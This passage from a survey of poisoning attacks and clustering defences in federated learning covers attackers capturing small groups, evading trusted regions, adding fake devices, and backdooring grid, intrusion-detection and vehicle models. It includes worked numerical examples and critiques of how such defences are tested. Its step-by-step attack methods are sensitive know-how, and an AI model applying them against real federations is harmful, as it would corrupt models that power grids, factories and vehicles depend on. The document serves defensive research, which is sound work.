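The earlier paper *Robust Federated Learning in a Heterogeneous Environment* (Ghosh, Hong and colleagues, 2019) dealt with different groups and attackers together. Suppose there are $m$ participants, and a share $\alpha < 1/2$ of them are attackers who may send anything. The honest participants belong to $K$ groups. The $M_i$ honest members of group $i$ all draw their data from the same distribution, and the server tries to find the best model for each group.

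Their method has three stages:

1. Each participant trains a model fully on its own data and sends it to the server.
2. The server clusters these models.
3. The server and the participants train one model per cluster, using a robust rule such as the trimmed mean.

If participants have plenty of data, models from the same group are close together and those from different groups are far apart, so the server can cluster them with a simple distance threshold. With less data, it uses a modified k-means. In each cluster, it finds the geometric median, averages only the models within a certain distance of it, and uses that average as the new centre, so that a few extreme models can't move the centre far.

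For the threshold version, the error of group $i$'s model is, up to constants and logarithmic factors, at most

$$\hat\alpha_i\,\frac{d}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{d}{\sqrt{n M_i}}, \qquad \hat\alpha_i = \frac{\alpha m}{M_i + \alpha m},$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters and $n$ the number of examples each participant holds. The first term is the harm from attackers and the second comes from limited data. Both shrink as participants collect more data, unlike the unavoidable error of a single shared model.

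The guarantee requires $\hat\alpha_i < 1/2$ for every group, which simplifies to

$$\alpha m < M_i .$$

The smallest group must have more honest members than there are attackers in the whole federation, since the attackers might all join it. The same condition followed from Allouah and colleagues' limit for a single model, where attackers had to be fewer than the honest participants with relevant data. Separate models don't remove this limit, but they make it easier to tolerate as many attackers as it allows. In the earlier one-parameter example, the median of all ten updates was 0. If the three honest participants with rare data have their own group and both attackers join it, that group's median is 1.

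The theory barely applies to neural networks. It assumes convex losses, whose local minima are all global, and the bound above is small only if $\sqrt{n}$ is much larger than $d$. With a million parameters, each participant would need more than a trillion examples. Ghosh, Hong and colleagues give bounds that depend less on $d$, under further assumptions. Sattler and colleagues also object that clustering by distance separates honest participants with different data, even when one model could serve them all.

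Ghosh, Hong and colleagues simulated 100 participants in five groups, starting with 60 percent of honest participants in the right cluster. Ordinary k-means still had about 40 percent in the wrong cluster at the end, while the modified version improved quickly. In a test on web search data with four groups and 30 percent attackers, the robust method had an error of 0.125, compared with 0.256 for k-means with plain averaging. However, the guarantee concerns attackers who concentrate on the smallest group, whereas these attackers sent randomly altered models and did not concentrate on that group.

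### Keeping several centres

Alharbi, Marcolino and colleagues propose RFCL, which combines a filter with separate models, in *Robust Federated Learning Method against Data and Model Poisoning Attacks*. In each round, the server compresses the participants' models with principal component analysis and clusters them with HDBSCAN. It calculates a centre for each cluster, ignoring members that look like outliers compared with the previous centre. It then averages the centres with the highest cosine similarity to each other, giving more weight to larger clusters.

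Participants in the selected clusters receive this combined model, and the rest receive only their own cluster's centre. An honest cluster with unusual data can therefore keep training, while a cluster of attackers gets its own poisoned model back.

The tests had 30 participants, of whom 3 to 18 were attackers. Alharbi and colleagues used five attacks, including label flipping and *A Little Is Enough*, and report that RFCL generally had the lowest error, even when attackers were the majority. But they measured the error of the combined model on ordinary test images, so we can't tell from the results how well the unselected clusters' models worked or how often the attackers caused a particular error.

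The server also needs a good estimate of the number of attackers. Alharbi and colleagues recommend a minimum cluster size of 18 to 24 for fewer than 12 expected attackers, and 9 to 12 for 15 or 18 attackers. A federation of 30 participants can't contain two clusters of 18, so the first setting allows at most one centre and RFCL works much like FLAME's clustering step.

The defence assumes that attackers don't know how it works. If they did, 18 attackers could form two clusters of nine with similar centres. A server that requires at least nine participants per cluster and selects two centres would then probably choose both of the attackers' centres. The 12 honest participants could still keep a usable model if they formed their own cluster, but the server would treat the attackers' model as the global one.

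### A majority in one group

The condition of Ghosh, Hong and colleagues points to the main objection to separate models, that attackers need a majority in only one group. Suppose 100 participants form ten equal groups. Six attackers are 6 percent of the federation, but if they all belong to the same group, they are 60 percent of that group. They can then set the median of the group's updates to whatever they want, and the four honest members receive the poisoned model.

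Attackers need fewer participants on their side to poison a model when there are more groups. The last column of the table shows how much a lone attacker would have to boost an update if the server used a plain average in each group.

| Equal groups | Members per group | Attackers for a majority in one group | Boost for a lone attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 51 | 100 |
| 2 | 50 | 26 | 50 |
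| 5 | 20 | 11 | 20 |
| 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| 20 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

Six randomly chosen participants would all come from the same one of ten groups only about once in 570,000 cases. But attackers may deliberately compromise similar devices, which probably hold similar data, or move corrupted participants from other groups into the one they want. With IFCA, they only have to name that group's model. Sattler and colleagues' server assigns a newcomer to the group whose stored updates most resemble the newcomer's, so a fake participant could get in by imitating them. Attackers who join from outside don't replace any honest members, so they would need 11 to outnumber a group of ten, still only 11 percent of the original federation's size.

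Random selection can lower the number further. With three attackers in a group of ten and three members selected each round, attackers are a majority of the selected members in about 18 percent of rounds.

Separate models confine the damage to the captured group. An attacker who wanted a majority in all ten groups would need to control 60 participants, compared with 51 for a single model. Grouping therefore makes it slightly harder to attack everyone but much easier to attack a chosen few, which a targeted attacker may well prefer to do.

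### Attacks on the grouping itself

Attackers can also do harm without capturing a group, by causing the server to group honest participants badly. Vo, Ma and colleagues (2025) designed two such attacks, Cluster-U-M and Cluster-U-D, in *Practical Poisoning Attacks with Limited Byzantine Clients in Clustered Federated Learning*. They tested both on FL+HC, which groups participants by hierarchical clustering of their updates, and on PACFL, which compares the main directions of variation in participants' data.

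Both attacks have two steps. The attackers first cause the server to group participants with different data. They then exploit client drift, the tendency of such participants to pull the model towards different optima, and increase the distance between each participant's best model and the group's average. If one honest participant's best parameter value is −1 and another's is 1, for example, a joint model at 0 already suits neither, and the second step makes the fit worse.

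The attacks harmed up to 54 percent of participants and reduced accuracy by up to 48 percent. Even when only 0.1 percent of participants were malicious, they harmed around 4 percent. In a federation of 1,000, that would be one attacker and about 40 victims, too many for one attacker to outvote. The attackers didn't need to know anything about the honest participants or the server's defence.

Adding FLTrust or FLAME to FL+HC did not stop the attacks, which still harmed up to 38 percent of participants. Those participants lost 18 to 38 percent of their accuracy. Both defences evaluate updates, so they may have little effect once honest participants are in the wrong groups.

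Cluster-U-M and Cluster-U-D are untargeted attacks that aim to lower overall accuracy. A backdoor attacker has to preserve ordinary accuracy, so mixing up the groups might even hurt the attack. The closest evidence on targeted attacks concerns personalised models, which participants adapt to their own data. *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* reports that its backdoor attack evaded defences with and without personalisation, even when only 0.5 percent of participants were compromised.

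### Checking updates within a group

A server with trusted data doesn't have to rely on an honest majority in each group. *EBS-CFL* (Li, Bao and colleagues, 2025) adds a check like FLTrust's to IFCA. The server trains each group's model on a small, clean public dataset to get a reference update. It then weights each participant's update by cosine similarity to the group's reference, discards updates with a negative similarity, and scales the rest to the reference's length. *EBS-CFL* also encodes the updates so that the server can do this without learning any participant's update or group.

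The check limits boosting, but poisoned updates that point in roughly the same direction as the reference can still affect the result. Suppose a group has four honest participants who send (1, 0.1) and six attackers who send (0.9, −0.8), and the reference is also (1, 0.1). The poisoned updates have a similarity of 0.68 to the reference, so the server gives them about two thirds of full weight. The result is about (0.87, −0.29), compared with (0.94, −0.44) for a plain average. The attack is weaker, but the second parameter still moves in the attackers' direction.

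As with other defences that use trusted data, the public dataset also has to represent every group, including the rare ones.

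## How well do clustering defences hold up in comparative tests and against informed attackers?

Most test results for clustering defences come from their designers, who also chose the attacks, data and training settings. Results are more mixed in studies that test several defences under the same conditions. Clustering often stops targeted attacks when participants have similar data and few of them are malicious. It does much worse when participants' data differ or when the attackers poison very little data.

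### Six defences against one attack

A 2024 study compared three clustering defences with Krum, the coordinate-wise median and CONTRA, which lowers the reputation of participants whose updates look suspiciously similar. The clustering defences all compress the updates, form two clusters with k-means and discard the smaller one. For compression, one uses principal component analysis (PCA), another uses a version of PCA that can follow curved patterns, and the third first removes sparse irregularities from the updates.

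The attackers used Bhagoji and colleagues' alternating minimisation, which boosts the targeted error while keeping the update close to honest ones. With 100 participants, 10 percent of them malicious, the attack never succeeded against the clustering defences on images of clothing. The number of participants affected the clustering defences much less than it affected Krum, the median and CONTRA. With 20 participants, the attack typically succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against those three, but usually less than 15 percent of the time against clustering.

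Clustering began to fail when 20 percent of participants were malicious, and at 40 percent the attack succeeded almost every time against all six defences. The researchers point out that discarding the smaller cluster fails once the attackers form the larger one. But 40 attackers among 100 participants are a minority, so their cluster must have included some honest participants. For example, two-means might separate 25 honest participants with unusual data from everyone else. The server would then keep 75 updates, 40 of them poisoned, and the attackers' share would rise from 40 to 53 percent.

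All six defences did worse as participants' data became less alike. Even so, the comparison probably makes clustering look more effective than it is, because the attackers tried to stay close to the honest average and did nothing to mislead k-means. Each run also lasted only 20 rounds.

### Seventeen defences against fifteen attacks

In *SoK*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison, testing 17 defences against 15 attacks. They used two image collections, two training methods, and both IID data and a Dirichlet split with $\alpha = 0.5$, for a total of 2,040 combinations. The table shows results in percent for handwritten digits under the training method closer to FedAvg, each averaged over seven attacks, most of them backdoors.

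| Server's rule | Attack success, similar data | Attack success, different data | Accuracy, different data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 90.9 | 75.7 | 83.6 |
| Krum | 20.0 | 45.8 | 86.7 |
| FLTrust | 21.0 | 13.8 | 91.9 |
| FoolsGold | 76.0 | 35.5 | 24.8 |
| Auror | 19.1 | 68.4 | 84.2 |
| DeepSight | 23.5 | 54.0 | 96.6 |
| SignGuard | 26.0 | 43.6 | 96.9 |
| FLAME | 6.3 | 40.3 | 96.8 |

The last four rows are clustering defences. DeepSight compares what the models' outputs and final layers suggest about the training data, while SignGuard compares how many values in each update are positive or negative. All four defences worked well when participants had similar data, but lost much of their advantage over plain averaging when the data differed. The attack success rate under FLAME was 85 percentage points lower than under plain averaging with similar data, and 35 points lower with differing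 data. Auror's advantage shrank from 72 points to 7.

High accuracy on ordinary images does not show that a defence has stopped the attacks. When participants' data differed, the model trained with FLAME classified 96.8 percent of ordinary images correctly, but the attacks still succeeded 40 percent of the time on average. That average could hide large differences between attacks, since it would be about the same if three of the seven nearly always worked and the other four hardly ever did.

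FLTrust was the only defence in the table that kept the average attack success rate below 25 percent in both settings. However, its server had clean data from the same distribution as the participants' data, and many federations couldn't provide such data. Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost no robust defence exists against targeted or untargeted attacks when participants have different data.

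They also rank the defences by a single score:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy under attack}}{\text{accuracy without an attack}} + 1 - \text{attack success rate}.$$

A perfect defence scores 2. The best ones scored about 1.8 when participants had similar data and 1.6 when their data differed. A score of 1.6 can describe very different results, because a defence can get it by preserving all of the model's accuracy while 40 percent of attacks succeed, or by stopping every attack while losing 40 percent of the accuracy.

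The most effective backdoors in this benchmark were often the simplest. On CIFAR-10, a basic attack in which every attacker adds the same small patch succeeded 74.2 percent of the time, averaged over all defences and settings. Neurotoxin, which avoids the parameters that honest participants change most, succeeded 25.5 percent of the time, and alternating minimisation only 5.1 percent. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of settings that the elaborate attacks require. An attacker with time to tune those settings might do far better, so the low figures are weak evidence that the defences stop such attacks. Badly chosen settings can also hurt a defence. For example, FoolsGold did not run with the settings it had in the tests of model poisoning on CIFAR-10.

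### When attackers poison very little data

Clustering depends on a difference between honest and poisoned updates, which attackers can reduce by poisoning fewer examples. In *DROP*, Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025) tested this with 50 participants, a fifth of them malicious. They used CIFAR-10 images with an IID split, and the server selected half of the participants in each round. The attackers added a trigger to images from a single class, such as planes, and labelled them as another, such as horses.

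The number of poisoned images was 1.25, 2.5 or 5 percent of the number of clean ones. At the lowest rate, a participant with 1,000 images would have about a dozen poisoned images. The table shows accuracy without an attack and the attack success rate at each level of poisoning, in percent.

| Defence | Accuracy, no attack | Attack success, 1.25% poison | Attack success, 2.5% poison | Attack success, 5% poison |
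|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.6 | 85.5 | 96.6 | 98.4 |
| Multi-Krum | 85.7 | 86.0 | 97.5 | 98.6 |
| FLTrust | 87.7 | 90.4 | 96.7 | 98.1 |
| FLAME | 85.1 | 88.7 | 96.8 | 99.4 |
| DROPlet | 87.3 | 91.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| DROP | 76.1 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 |

Syros and colleagues designed the last two defences. DROPlet uses agglomerative clustering to form two groups and treats the larger one as trustworthy. The server also gives each participant a penalty score, which rises whenever the participant is in the smaller group and falls otherwise. The server can exclude participants with high scores, so attackers who have a majority in one round may still be unable to contribute.

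DROPlet was ineffective when the attackers poisoned 1.25 percent and nearly perfect when they poisoned 2.5 percent, so testing it at only one of these levels would be misleading about the other.

DROP adds a step that doesn't depend on finding the attackers. After clustering, the server uses a small set of clean images to generate artificial ones. It then trains a copy of the shared model on these to match the average outputs of the accepted models. The artificial images are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the copy has little opportunity to learn the backdoor. The copy also learns less about ordinary images. Even without an attack, accuracy was 11.5 points lower than in the undefended federation. A training run took about two hours with DROP, compared with 30 minutes for DROPlet.

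Training settings also affect whether a defence works. Syros and colleagues varied the training step size, the batch size and the number of passes through local data. They then picked ten combinations in which the undefended model was at least 80 percent accurate and the backdoor succeeded at least 85 percent of the time. None of the seven earlier defences they tested gave good protection in all ten. FLAME did reasonably well in some but failed when participants took small steps, which leave poisoned updates closer to honest ones.

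DROP kept the average attack success rate to 1.93 percent across these settings, with accuracy between 62.6 and 80.5 percent. Because the researchers selected settings in which the attack worked, the test doesn't measure how often an ordinary federation would be vulnerable. But it shows that an operator could make a defence ineffective just by choosing a different step size.

DROP's protection on CIFAR-10 disappeared when the researchers used a Dirichlet split. The backdoor succeeded 88.7 percent of the time at $\alpha = 1$, 93.0 percent at $\alpha = 10$ and 80.6 percent at $\alpha = 100$. The last result is surprising, because a split with $\alpha = 100$ is almost even. A participant who would have 100 images of each class in a perfectly even split typically has about 90 to 110, roughly the variation a random split produces by chance. Such a small difference in the data seems unlikely to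 explain a rise from 1.3 to 80.6 percent, so the results may also vary a lot between runs. DROP did much better on handwritten characters, with backdoor success rates of 16.5, 4.8 and 1.8 percent.

FLAME's results also depend heavily on the data. It held the backdoor's success rate to 5 percent on handwritten characters with 1.25 percent poisoning, close to its result on IID digits in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues. Its failures on CIFAR-10 suggest that good results on simple greyscale images are weak evidence of how it will perform on harder tasks.

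### Why a relative gain is not a success rate

Attackers can also strengthen label flipping by changing the labels of other classes, as in the BoTPA method from *Partner in Crime* (Sun, Sugrim and colleagues, 2024). Suppose the attackers want the model to classify dogs as cats. They first relabel their dogs as cats and train their own model on the result. They then look for other classes whose images change this model in much the same way as the dogs do, and give those images soft labels, which are split between several classes. A picture of a deer might be labelled 80 percent deer and 20 percent cat. The aim is to blur the boundary between dogs and cats without making any single label look very wrong.

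Sun and colleagues added BoTPA to existing attacks, with 5 to 30 percent of participants malicious, and measured the relative increase in attack success. For model poisoning, the increase was 13.3 to 94.7 percent under Krum and Multi-Krum, 2.6 to 49.2 percent under the median, and 2.9 to 63.5 percent under FLAME.

These percentages are relative increases in the attack success rate, not the success rates themselves. If the original attack succeeds 2 percent of the time under FLAME, a relative increase of 63.5 percent raises this to about 3.3 percent, and the defence still works. If the original rate is 50 percent, it rises to about 82 percent. A large relative gain can also be a sign that the original attack was weak. An attack can gain 94.7 percent only if it originally succeeded at most 51 percent of the time, because the new rate can't exceed 100 percent.

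The ranges therefore show that BoTPA can make existing attacks stronger under all four defences, but they don't show whether any defence failed. BoTPA is not strictly an adaptive attack, because the attackers choose their labels before training and don't design them around a particular defence. The defenders in these tests didn't adapt to BoTPA either.

### Attackers who stay inside the trusted region

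A defence that filters updates has a trusted region, the set of updates the server accepts. In *Good Gradients Poison Your Model*, Zhao, Shi and colleagues distinguish hard regions, where the server discards every update outside, from soft ones, where it gives distant updates less weight. Because honest updates differ, the region has to include updates some distance from its centre, and an attacker can craft poisoned updates that fall within it.

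The attacker estimates the centre, for example from the last change to the shared model, then sends harmful updates that the defence would still accept. One such update does little damage, but the damage builds up if all the attackers push in the same direction for many rounds.

Making the region smaller doesn't necessarily help. In the example of ten updates, suppose the server knows the honest average, (0.77, 0.36), and accepts every update within a fixed radius of it. The radius must be at least 0.86 to include the two honest participants with rare data. The three attackers can then each send (0.77, −0.50), which lowers the second parameter of the average from 0.36 to 0.10.

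A radius of 0.35 forces the attackers to stay much closer, at about (0.77, 0.01). But it also excludes the participants with rare data, and the second parameter of the average drops to 0.07. The smaller radius gives a worse result because losing the rare data does more harm than restricting the attackers prevents.

Zhao and colleagues tested their attack on federations of 1,000 to 3,400 participants, with a tenth of them taking part in each round. The attack is untargeted, and their "attack success rate" is the model's error rate on ordinary test images. Under FoolsGold, the error rate on CIFAR-10 reached 90.0 percent, no better than guessing among ten classes. It was 79.3 percent under SignGuard and 45.6 percent under Multi-Krum, but only 17.9 percent under FLAME.

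FLAME may have done well partly because Zhao and colleagues fitted the attack to the wrong kind of boundary. They classify FLAME's region as soft, although its clustering step rejects updates outright. An older attack in the same comparison, FedPerturb, changes only a few well-chosen parameters and raised the error under FLAME to 76.5 percent. This agrees with the earlier calculation that distances over a whole model can hide a large change to a small part of it.

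None of this shows how well a backdoor would work under the same limits. A backdoor has to change particular behaviour and preserve the rest, so the attacker has fewer directions to choose from. But it may need a much smaller total change than an attack that ruins the model.

### How many attackers are realistic?

Many of these tests assume that 20 percent or more of the participants are malicious. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr, Kairouz and Ramage argued in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2022) that realistic shares are far smaller. This is a strong objection for phones, because if 0.1 percent of a large population is malicious and the server selects 50 phones at random each round, only about 5 percent of rounds include an attacker.

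The objection also implies that a server which always discards the smaller of two clusters would reject only honest participants in the other 95 percent of rounds. Even a good detector would reject mostly honest participants when attackers are rare. Suppose it catches 95 percent of attackers and wrongly rejects 5 percent of honest participants. If 0.1 percent of participants are malicious, about 98 percent of those it rejects are honest. That share falls to about a third if 10 percent of participants are malicious.

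Zhang and colleagues reply that the 2022 study considered only small numbers of attackers, so the effect of larger groups remained unclear. That justifies testing larger groups, but it isn't evidence that such groups exist. A better reply is that small shares have sometimes been enough. Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed only 0.01 percent of participants to plant a backdoor in a word predictor, though they relied on boosting their updates and the server used a plain average. Attackers can also raise their share easily if anyone can register with the federation, as PoisonedFL assumes, or if malware can spread between devices, as XFED assumes.

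A federation's size does not by itself protect it. Zhao and colleagues attribute the weakness of many earlier attacks in large federations to the low chance that the server selects a malicious participant. This explanation holds if the number of attackers stays the same as the federation grows. But if a fifth of 1,000 participants are malicious, a random selection of 100 still contains 20 attackers on average.

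The argument from small shares hardly applies to small federations. A single compromised member already makes up 10 percent of a federation of ten companies and 5 percent of a federation of 20, and it normally takes part in every round. Companies may be much harder to breach than phones, so the risk depends on how likely one, two or three breaches are. For a federation of ten, tests with 10 to 30 percent malicious participants are reasonable, while a test with 40 percent assumes that attackers have breached four of the companies.

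### What a sound test has to report

A low attack success rate is evidence of a good defence only if main-task accuracy stays high. In one test by Syros and colleagues, with a Dirichlet split at $\alpha = 10$, FLAME reduced the backdoor's success rate on CIFAR-10 to zero, but the model's accuracy was 10 percent, the same as guessing, so it had not learned the main task either.

Researchers should also run each defence without attackers. This shows how much the defence harms performance in ordinary use (DROP lowered accuracy by 11.5 points) and gives the baseline for judging the attack success rate.

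Overall accuracy can hide harm to participants with rare data. Suppose two of 100 participants have rare data, and a defence lowers their accuracy from 90 to 40 percent without affecting anyone else. Average accuracy falls by only one point. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Syros and colleagues report accuracy separately for such participants, so a defence could do well in either comparison even if the shared model works poorly for the participants who most need it to learn from their data.

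Two related measures are the share of honest participants that the server rejects and how often it rejects the same ones. With an average rejection rate of 10 percent, a server could reject a random tenth of honest participants in each round, and everybody would still contribute to about 90 percent of rounds. It could also reject the same tenth every time, and those participants would never contribute.

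Finally, the test should include an attacker who knows the defence and has tuned the attack against it. This attacker should know which parameters the server compares and how it chooses the trusted cluster, and should be able to vary the amount of poison, because DROPlet's success depended on that amount. Researchers should repeat the test with several training settings and report attack success throughout training. Syros and colleagues found that the success rate under FLAME swung widely between rounds, so the result depended on when training stopped.

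## What changes when the participants are machines in a grid, a factory or a vehicle?

In a cyber-physical system, a targeted error can affect equipment. A poisoned model might miss a fault on a power line, misclassify a voltage disturbance, or label an intrusion as normal traffic. Operators have defences that a phone service lacks, because they usually own the devices and can often measure what the model predicts.

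### From a wrong label to physical harm

The harm an error does depends on what else protects the equipment. Suppose a model monitors a motor for bearing faults, and attackers poison it so that it misses 80 percent of them. If a separate temperature switch stops the motor in 95 percent of fault cases, whether or not the model detects the fault, only 4 percent of faults go undetected. If the operator removed the switch because the model seemed good enough, 80 percent go undetected, even though the attack success rate is the same.

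False alarms can also be harmful. A model that misclassifies normal operation as a fault could stop a production line unnecessarily, and disconnecting a healthy power line may overload others.

Attackers also differ in how much they control when the poisoning does harm. An attacker who has taught an intrusion detector to ignore a certain kind of attack can launch that attack at any time, but one who has taught a model to miss bearing faults must wait for a fault or damage a bearing.

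Some federated models, such as those in self-driving vehicles, choose actions instead of labels. *Securing Autonomous Vehicle Systems via Twin-Aware Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes backdoors for such models, including one in which each vehicle's behaviour looks harmless alone but their combined actions degrade the system. The usual attack success rate counts wrong labels, so it would not measure this damage.

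Most experiments on targeted poisoning measure only a classifier's errors. They show that an attacker can cause a wrong label, but not how often that label would lead to damage.

### Misreading power disturbances

*Targeted Adversarial Poisoning Attack Against Robust Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Zhang and Sikdar, 2025) studied a model that classifies voltage signals from a power grid. The signals were normal or showed one of four disturbances: a third harmonic, a fifth harmonic, a voltage dip or a transient. A harmonic is a steady distortion at a multiple of the mains frequency, while a transient is brief. The attackers wanted the model to mistake third harmonics for transients, which could lead an engineer to look for a passing event when the cause is permanent. Zhang and Sikdar mention blackouts as a possible result of poisoning but measured only classification.

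They first proposed a defence against boosted updates. The server calculates the length of each participant's complete model, $\lVert w_i \rVert$, and discards the longest and the shortest. It then moves the shared model a tenth of the way towards the average of the rest:

$$w_{t+1} = 0.9\,w_t + \frac{0.1}{N-2}\sum_{k \in T} w_k ,$$

where $N$ is the number of models received and $T$ contains the ones that remain. Without an attack, a model trained this way classified every test signal correctly.

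The rule discards only one overlong model per round, so if two attackers boost their updates, the server keeps one of them. It also ignores direction. In the earlier example of ten updates, suppose the shared model starts the round at (10, 0). The models of honest participants with common data have length 11.0, the poisoned ones 10.9, and those of honest participants with rare data 10.2. The server discards one model trained on common data and one trained on rare data, and keeps all three poisoned ones. The average change of the remaining eight is (0.86, −0.13), which is worse than the plain average of (0.81, 0.01).

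Zhang and Sikdar then designed an attack, TAPA, to get past this rule. The attacker trains a generator network to produce artificial signals, using the current shared model to evaluate them. The attacker keeps the signals that the shared model assigns to the requested class, until there are 500 for each class. An attacker whose device has never recorded a third harmonic can therefore still produce examples of one to mislabel. This works only once the shared model is reasonably accurate, so the attackers behave honestly until its accuracy reaches 50 percent.

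Next, the attacker trains an honest model on the artificial signals and records its length, $M_b$. They then relabel the targeted signals, both real and artificial, and train a poisoned model of length $M_m$ to minimise

$$L_{\text{CE}} + \lvert M_b - M_m \rvert ,$$

where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary classification loss on the relabelled data. The second term keeps the poisoned model about as long as an honest one. The attacker doesn't boost the result.

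The test federation had ten nodes with non-IID data. The attackers controlled one, two or three of them, and the server selected six, eight or ten per round. TAPA never worked with one corrupted node. With two or three, its success rate eventually reached 100 percent, while accuracy on the other four classes stayed above 99 percent. With two corrupted nodes and six selected, its success rate averaged 77.4 percent over 100 rounds. Two competing attacks, PoisonGAN (which boosts its updates) and a targeted version of Fang and colleagues' attack on the trimmed mean, failed completely in this setting.

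The existing trimmed mean protected better against TAPA than the new rule did. With six of the ten nodes selected, TAPA's average success rate against the trimmed mean was 19.9 percent with two corrupted nodes and 55.7 percent with three. TAPA failed when all ten nodes took part. But Fang and colleagues' attack reached a success rate of 87.9 percent against the trimmed mean with three corrupted nodes and six selected, so neither rule was safe against both attacks.

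Zhang and Sikdar conclude that an attacker needs at least two nodes, but their selection method makes this uncertain. They fixed the number of attackers in each round at its expected value, rounded to a whole number. With six of ten nodes selected, the expected value is 0.6 for one corrupted node and 1.2 for two, so both cases guaranteed one attacker per round. Yet the attack's success rate rose from 0 with one corrupted node to 77.4 percent with two. The second attacker may often have taken one of the remaining places, or its data may have suited the attack better.

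TAPA is also easier to detect than the accuracy on the other classes suggests. Overall accuracy averaged about 85 to 90 percent under the attack, compared with 100 percent for the clean model. A server with test signals from every class would detect the drop.

### Intrusion detectors and vehicles

An attacker can flip labels in a federated intrusion detector by marking attack traffic as normal. In *WeiDetect* (2025), the attackers flip the labels of several classes so that no single class stands out. *BRFID* (2026) describes a detector made of 300 decision trees, 100 of which come from a participant who has relabelled attack traffic as benign. If the trees decide by majority vote and the corrupted ones always vote "benign", the detector catches an attack only when more than 150 of the 200 honest trees recognise it. That is more than 75 percent of the honest trees, compared with more than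 50 percent if all the trees were honest.

This is hardest for types of attack that honest participants have rarely seen. In *BRFID*, one participant receives 60 percent of the examples of each attack type. If that participant is corrupted, the honest ones have at most 40 percent between them. *BRFID* classifies the poisoning as an availability attack, because the attacker wants to lower detection of attacks in general rather than cause one particular error.

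Demir, Erpek and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks*, tested a poisoner with a narrower aim in a simulated network of 100 vehicles, 94 of which had data. The vehicles broadcast their position, speed and acceleration, and each trained a model to recognise messages from an attacker flooding the network. The poisoner relabelled these messages as benign. The table shows the percentage of malicious messages that the vehicles' models then missed when the poisoner chose the vehicles that were connected to others most of the time.

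| Poisoned vehicles | Half of the malicious labels flipped | All of the malicious labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 45.9 | 54.2 |
| 47 | 51.4 | 69.9 |
| 70 | 65.1 | 85.6 |

Some of these misses are not due to poisoning, since a single vehicle that trained alone on clean data also missed 23.1 percent of malicious messages.

Demir and colleagues also planted a backdoor by changing the sender's position in some malicious messages to the coordinates (0, 0) and labelling them benign. When a vehicle trained alone, poisoning a tenth of its data made it miss 93.9 percent of malicious messages with the trigger. In the federation, the poisoner needed 70 vehicles to raise the miss rate to 90 percent, and with ten vehicles it was just above 20 percent. Averaging diluted the backdoor considerably, but the poisoner changed only training data and didn't boost any updates.

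These vehicles have no central server. Each one sends its model to its neighbours and averages the models it receives, so nobody can compare updates from the whole federation. *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security* (2025), an earlier study by the same group, found that the effects of poisoning still spread through several vehicles in turn. When the attackers flipped every label on the 70 vehicles with the most accurate models, average accuracy fell to 53.1 percent, close to guessing.

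Demir and colleagues propose a defence that clusters training messages instead of updates. Each vehicle compresses its messages to two dimensions and uses two-means clustering to find a malicious and a benign centre. It treats a message labelled benign as poisoned if the message lies closer to the malicious centre. At the setting they used for further tests, the defence caught 78 percent of the poisoned messages but also flagged 27 percent of the benign ones. It can help a vehicle that received false labels from outside, but it wouldn't stop an attacker who controls the vehicle's software, because they could switch the defence off.

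### Fake devices in a factory

Industrial devices often lose power or their connection, so a federation may have to let participants leave and rejoin. Xiao and colleagues used this to justify an attack in which every corrupted device creates several fake ones. The corrupted devices flip labels and average their poisoned models, and then every corrupted and fake device sends that average. The averaging is meant to remove differences between the attackers' models that a detector might notice.

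In the tests, the server selected five participants per round and used plain FedAvg. The federation had 50 participants before the attackers added five fakes per corrupted device. The table shows the share of selected models that came from attackers. The last column is the share that uniform random selection would give.

| Corrupted devices | Without fakes | With fakes, reported | With fakes, expected |
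|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3% | 22% | 20% |
| 5 | 11% | 27% | 40% |
| 10 | 21% | 41% | 60% |
| 15 | 30% | 58% | 72% |
| 20 | 39% | 66% | 80% |

The fakes clearly increased the attackers' share, but in most rows the increase was smaller than random selection would produce. The results without fakes fit random selection well, so the server may have selected participants differently when there were fakes, or the paper may have counted them differently.

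The attack worked against plain averaging. When the attackers relabelled airplanes as birds on CIFAR-10, five corrupted devices with seven fakes each lowered overall accuracy about as much as 20 corrupted devices without fakes. Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 stood in for the devices' measurements, and many of these studies likewise use non-industrial data.

FoolsGold penalises similar updates, so it might catch the attackers, who all send the same model. A defence that trusts the largest cluster would trust them instead. Ten corrupted devices, each with five fakes, make up 60 of 100 participants, and their identical models would form the largest and tightest cluster.

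*FDSFL* (2023) proposes a defence for industrial federations that compares every pair of updates by cosine similarity, clusters the updates and filters out those it classifies as malicious. Its abstract reports higher accuracy and lower attack success rates than earlier methods on three general datasets, with both IID and non-IID data, but gives no figures. Like ZeKoC, which was also intended for physical systems, the defence would need a reliable way to choose between clusters.

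### Late updates

Machines also differ in speed. If the server waits for the slowest device in every round, the others sit idle, so some federations are semi-asynchronous, meaning that at regular intervals the server combines whatever updates have arrived. A slow device may then compute its update from an old version of the shared model. The update's staleness is the number of rounds between that version and the round in which the server uses the update.

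A late honest model can look more suspicious than a poisoned one. In the example of ten updates, suppose the shared model is now at (10, 0) and moved by the honest average of (0.77, 0.36) in each of the last three rounds. A slow participant with common data started from the shared model of three rounds ago, at (7.69, −1.08), and returns a model at (8.69, −0.98). Punctual participants with common data return models near (11, 0.1), about 2.55 away from the slow participant's model. The attackers' models are 0.91 away from the punctual ones. A clustering defence that compares complete models would probably isolate the slow participant and group the attackers with the honest majority.

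The server can reduce this problem by subtracting the version each device started from. In the example, this makes the slow participant's update identical to the punctual participants' updates. In practice, an update computed from an older model will often still differ, for example because it repeats a correction the shared model has already made.

In *PoiSAFL*, Pang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) designed an untargeted attack that hides among late updates. They first confirmed that honest updates were more spread out in a semi-asynchronous federation than in an ordinary one, even when participants had IID data.

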